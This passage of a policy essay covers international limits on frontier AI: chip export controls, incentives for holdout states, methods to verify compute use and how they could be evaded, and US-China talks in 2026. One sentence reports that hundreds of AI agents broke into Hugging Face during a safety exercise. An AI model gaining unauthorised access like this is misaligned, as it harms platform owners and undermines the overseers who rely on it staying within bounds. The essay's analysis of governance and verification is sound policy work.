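The truce shows that governments can trade these controls away for unrelated benefits. Diplomacy also affects how strictly they enforce the controls that remain. When the American Treasury Secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have waited to protect relations with China. A safety rule that relies on the same powers could lapse in the next trade negotiation, however dangerous AI was at the time.

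Chip controls also depend on a supply chain that other states are trying to replace. China is spending heavily on its own chip industry, and each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips. Separately, frontier AI companies are turning from Nvidia to their own designs and to other suppliers. Nvidia had over 80% of the agreements to supply leading AI developers with computing power between 2023 and 2025, but a JPMorgan analysis reported by NDTV Profit puts its share of future agreements at 39%. This shift weakens Nvidia more than it weakens the controls, because nearly all the alternatives outside China still come from TSMC's factories, which need American, Dutch and Japanese machines. If China learned to make competitive chips in large numbers, the United States could no longer use the chip supply to limit training there or in any country China supplied.

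Other governments have reason to resent a system in which so few states hold this power. In January 2026 the United States set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China, including checks on remote users. By December Nvidia had stopped selling the best of these chips there. Customers in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 for over two weeks because of a letter their governments had no part in. Such reversals encourage even friendly states to look for suppliers that Washington cannot cut off. A treaty could give them a vote on when to restrict chips or models, but the United States would then give up some of its freedom to decide alone.

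## States that stay outside an agreement

Some governments might join a treaty on AI in return for a vote on chip controls, but no treaty binds a state that refuses to sign. Such a state can offer land, electricity and legal protection to developers restricted elsewhere without breaking any promise.

### Why a state would host banned research

Suppose that hosting a banned project is worth 10 to a country, in investment, taxes, jobs and a share of the results. The project also does expected damage of 50 to the world, meaning the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The host bears 5 of that 50, and everyone else bears 45. The host's own balance is

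10 − 5 = 5

so it accepts the project, although the world as a whole loses 40. If other states impose a penalty of 8, the balance becomes 10 − 5 − 8 = −3, and the country does better to refuse.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what could change a government's decision. If the government is certain to be penalized, any penalty above 5 is enough. If other countries have only an even chance of discovering the project, a penalty of 8 counts as 4 and the government still hosts, so the penalty would have to exceed 10. A reward also works, since a payment of 6 for refusing is better than a gain of 5 from hosting. Persuasion can work too, since a government that came to expect world damage of 150 would put its own share at 15 and refuse the project without a penalty or reward.

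If governments weigh only their own gains and losses, small countries are the most likely to host AI research that is restricted elsewhere. A country with 1% of the world's people and wealth would bear only a small share of any worldwide damage, while a large data centre might bring it as much money as it would bring a larger country. Extinction is an exception, because a small country would lose everyone too. A government that believed in that danger would need no penalty to deter it, but one that thought the danger exaggerated would consider only the investment.

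Governments may also stay out for reasons other than money. They may want AI's military uses, suspect the members of cheating, or resent a treaty that others control, as the United States and China would at first control MIRI's. In July 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A ban that took effect while American and Chinese companies owned all the best models might look like such an injustice. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

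### Who would pay for the penalty

Sanctions also cost the states that impose them. Suppose the penalty of 8 costs its sponsors 6 in total, and nine states bear equal shares of the remaining 45 in damage. Each gains 5 if the project stops, so none would pay the whole 6 alone. If all nine split the cost, each pays 0.67 and has a net gain of 4.33. But each would prefer to pay nothing and let the other eight act, and if enough of them reason this way, nobody imposes the penalty.

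A single large state can solve this problem. If one state bears 20 of the damage, it gains even if it pays the full 6 alone. This is one reason to care more about whether Washington and Beijing agree than about how many states sign. The same reasoning favours penalties that cost little to impose. A state that refuses to sell AI chips to a holdout loses some profit on chips but can keep trading in everything else.

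Large states may drop a penalty, however, when it conflicts with their other interests. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming a group to restrict its sale. In 2008 the group exempted India from its central restriction, largely because the United States wanted closer relations with India. A state that stayed outside an AI agreement could hope for similar treatment if it were a useful ally or a good customer.

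### How many states must join

Scher and colleagues think a halt must eventually cover every country, because any country left out would continue towards superintelligence. They roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also estimate that if China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

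The first estimate is close to the average seven-month delay that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, although followers may need longer once they have no leader to copy. The second is more of a guess because nobody has measured how fast a third country could build a frontier industry while the two largest tried to stop it.

MIRI proposes starting with two countries because most frontier development takes place in them and few governments can ignore both. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to join once they understand the risks, and the coalition would offer benefits to reluctant ones. It could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against those that still refused. Their last resort is to "disrupt ASI development if needed", which could mean sabotage or an attack. Carrying out that threat against a country with nuclear weapons or a powerful ally would be dangerous.

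The NPT gives this plan some support. The United States and the Soviet Union, also bitter rivals, negotiated its main terms and then persuaded most of the world to accept them, partly by promising help with peaceful nuclear power. But China and France joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four now have nuclear weapons. Four failures in more than half a century is a respectable record for a treaty meant to slow the spread of the bomb, but a single failure would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence.

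A smaller coalition may be enough for less ambitious aims. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that for a time the United States might not need an agreement at all. If export controls and very strong security preserved its lead, it could regulate its own companies without fearing that others would reach the frontier. A lead of seven months might allow safety tests that delay each model by a few weeks, but not a halt of several years.

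### What denying chips would achieve

A country outside the coalition would find it very hard to make its own advanced chips. Companies in the United States design most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those produced outside China, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. So the coalition could deny chips to most of the world with the help of a few suppliers, without having to win over every country where research might move.

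But each of those suppliers would have to cooperate. In November 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed an American bill to tighten exports of chip-making equipment to China and said such controls were his country's decision, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. China claims Taiwan, and most states do not recognise the island as a country, so negotiators would also have to find a way to bind TSMC that Beijing could accept.

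China, now a target of chip controls, would have to help enforce them. In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could buy under licence because they were trying to build their own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought they were "probably many years behind". If they catch up, the treaty will need China, by then a second large supplier, to refuse to sell to states outside it.

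An embargo also leaves a country with the chips it already has. Suppose a holdout owns 10,000 H100s when sales stop, and each year a tenth of its chips fail while better methods triple what each remaining chip can achieve. Its effective capacity then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 a year, reaching almost 20 times its original level after three years. Without the embargo, its capacity would grow much faster, but the embargo would not keep the country below a fixed level of ability unless research on training methods also slowed. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to locate existing chips early, and they warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more chips will spread and the harder the supply chain will be to control.

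### Which data centres outsiders could find

A member state can let inspectors into its data centres, but a state outside the agreement has not promised to, so other governments have to rely on satellites, shipping records, spies and informants. Which projects they could find depends on how much electricity each one needs. The figures below assume that each H100 chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and runs at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

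| Number of H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Under 3 hours | 12 days |

A 140-megawatt site needs a high-voltage connection and rows of cooling machines, which analysts can see in satellite images. A 14-megawatt site uses about as much power as a factory, and outsiders might overlook it unless they had a reason to look. A thousand chips use roughly as much power as a thousand American homes and would fit in one large room of an ordinary data centre. Outsiders therefore have a fair chance of noticing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in American state laws, if the developer is in a hurry. They would probably miss a run of 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft, if they looked only for buildings and power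 lines.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. They expect the search to become harder because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. Chips also pass through a narrow supply chain before they are dispersed. However, tracking new chips would not reveal those that a state hid before the tracking began, and smugglers have moved large numbers of chips even under existing controls.

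### How inspectors could check what chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still check that nobody is using them for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart assess methods for checking this, which differ greatly in how ready they are and how much they would reveal.

| Method | What it could establish | How ready it is | What the host would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips have not left the site | Usable now | The site and the number of chips |
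| Location signals from the chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering | Possibly only the general area |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups cannot train one large model together | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Access to the hardware, but no code |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | The site's records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, inside that data centre |
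| A sealed processor beside each chip | The chip is doing the declared work | One version could take under two years to design and test | Very little, if the seal holds |

Location signals work by having a server send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip over fibre within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer from the declared location.

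Slow links between groups of chips can hinder the joint training of a large model while still letting each group run one. Suppose a group of 128 chips runs a model with 400 billion parameters and writes 50,000 fragments of text a second. At about 4 bytes each, that is 200 kilobytes a second, so a link that carries one megabyte a second is fast enough. To train such a model together, groups have to exchange updates to its weights. One full set of updates is as large as the model, 800 gigabytes, and would take more than nine days to send over the same link. Developers are finding ways to compress the updates and exchange them less often. Shrinking the updates a hundredfold would cut the transfer to a little over two hours, so inspectors would have to lower the speed limit as methods improved.

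Inspectors could also check how a site's chip-hours were used. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.3% of that total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for nearly 99% of the site's chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 28 million chip-hours, more than the site has in 90 days, so inspectors could rule it out by counting the chips. A low limit leaves a larger margin of safety but makes violations much easier to hide among ordinary work.

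Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart examined needed years of research and development before anyone could use them. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance, some built into or attached to the chips and others relying on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They too found that much of the technology did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with more access can often do without the missing devices. MIRI's draft takes this approach and would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

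Governments will least want to give that access, since it could expose training methods and military work. Even from a count of chips, a rival could learn how much computing power the country could turn to military use, and a list of addresses would help it choose targets in a war. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their treaty.

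### Whether racing is safer than restraint

McGinnis called verification of an AI treaty a "nonstarter" in 2010. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even at short notice, if governments want it enough to open their data centres.

Those who share his doubt often conclude that a careful country should race to develop the technology before a less careful one does. In November 2026 Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would go on without him.

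Suppose that a race carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000, for an expected loss of 100. Under a treaty, the rival cheats without being caught with probability *q*. A state that has kept its word then expects to lose 300, because the rival may dominate it or cause the catastrophe anyway. Keeping the treaty is better than racing if

300 × q < 100

which means that *q* must be below one in three. If the race carries only a 1% chance of catastrophe, its expected loss is 10, and *q* has to be below 1 in 30. Someone who fears the race can therefore accept quite a leaky inspection system, while someone who doesn't will demand a nearly perfect one.

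Experts differ on the size of that risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

The case for racing also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to do that. If they are right, it hardly matters which country wins, and a government that understood this would gain nothing by cheating. If control turns out to be fairly easy, the main danger is who owns the technology, and restraint by one side looks much more foolish. A government that doesn't know how hard control will be can still support research on inspection devices, since it would need them for a treaty and could use many of them to regulate its own companies.

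### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model anyone may build. The declaration adopted at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 is voluntary, so a government can endorse it and change nothing at home. In September, 22 leaders called for control of frontier models.

Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention, a treaty in which states first accept general aims and procedures and negotiate binding limits later. The ozone agreement began this way. A 1985 convention set no limits, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. A doubtful government gives up little by joining at the first stage, but it can then decline the binding limits. The United States, for example, joined the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions.

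The American government opposes global rules on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", although he said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called that month for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

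China's government speaks more favourably of international rules. In Shanghai in July, Xi called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation", and in November China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI.

Two Chinese advisers have called for AI safety rules, but not for a halt. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI, said development mattered most. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Another adviser, Gong Ke, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that they were responding to new appeals for caution from the heads of Anthropic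 and OpenAI. Advisers do not speak for the government, but their proposals would fit an agreement on testing and reporting much better than a ban.

The two governments have begun discussing such measures. They held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

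In their announcements, the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. MIRI's draft uses almost the same word for a system that nobody has built, so a ban on superintelligence would cover every chatbot if the word had the White House's meaning.

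The incident channel also needs a definition of an incident. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

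On 10 November Bessent said he also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Such an exchange could help the two countries' testers apply similar standards, but it would not oblige either government to stop a release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri went further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing discussion of what developers must do before they release a system.

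Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding covers military use of AI and does not limit what developers may build.

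The US and Chinese governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The outcome of that round is unclear. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The American hosts had centred the summit's agenda on deregulation and, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, presented AI mainly as a field for innovation.
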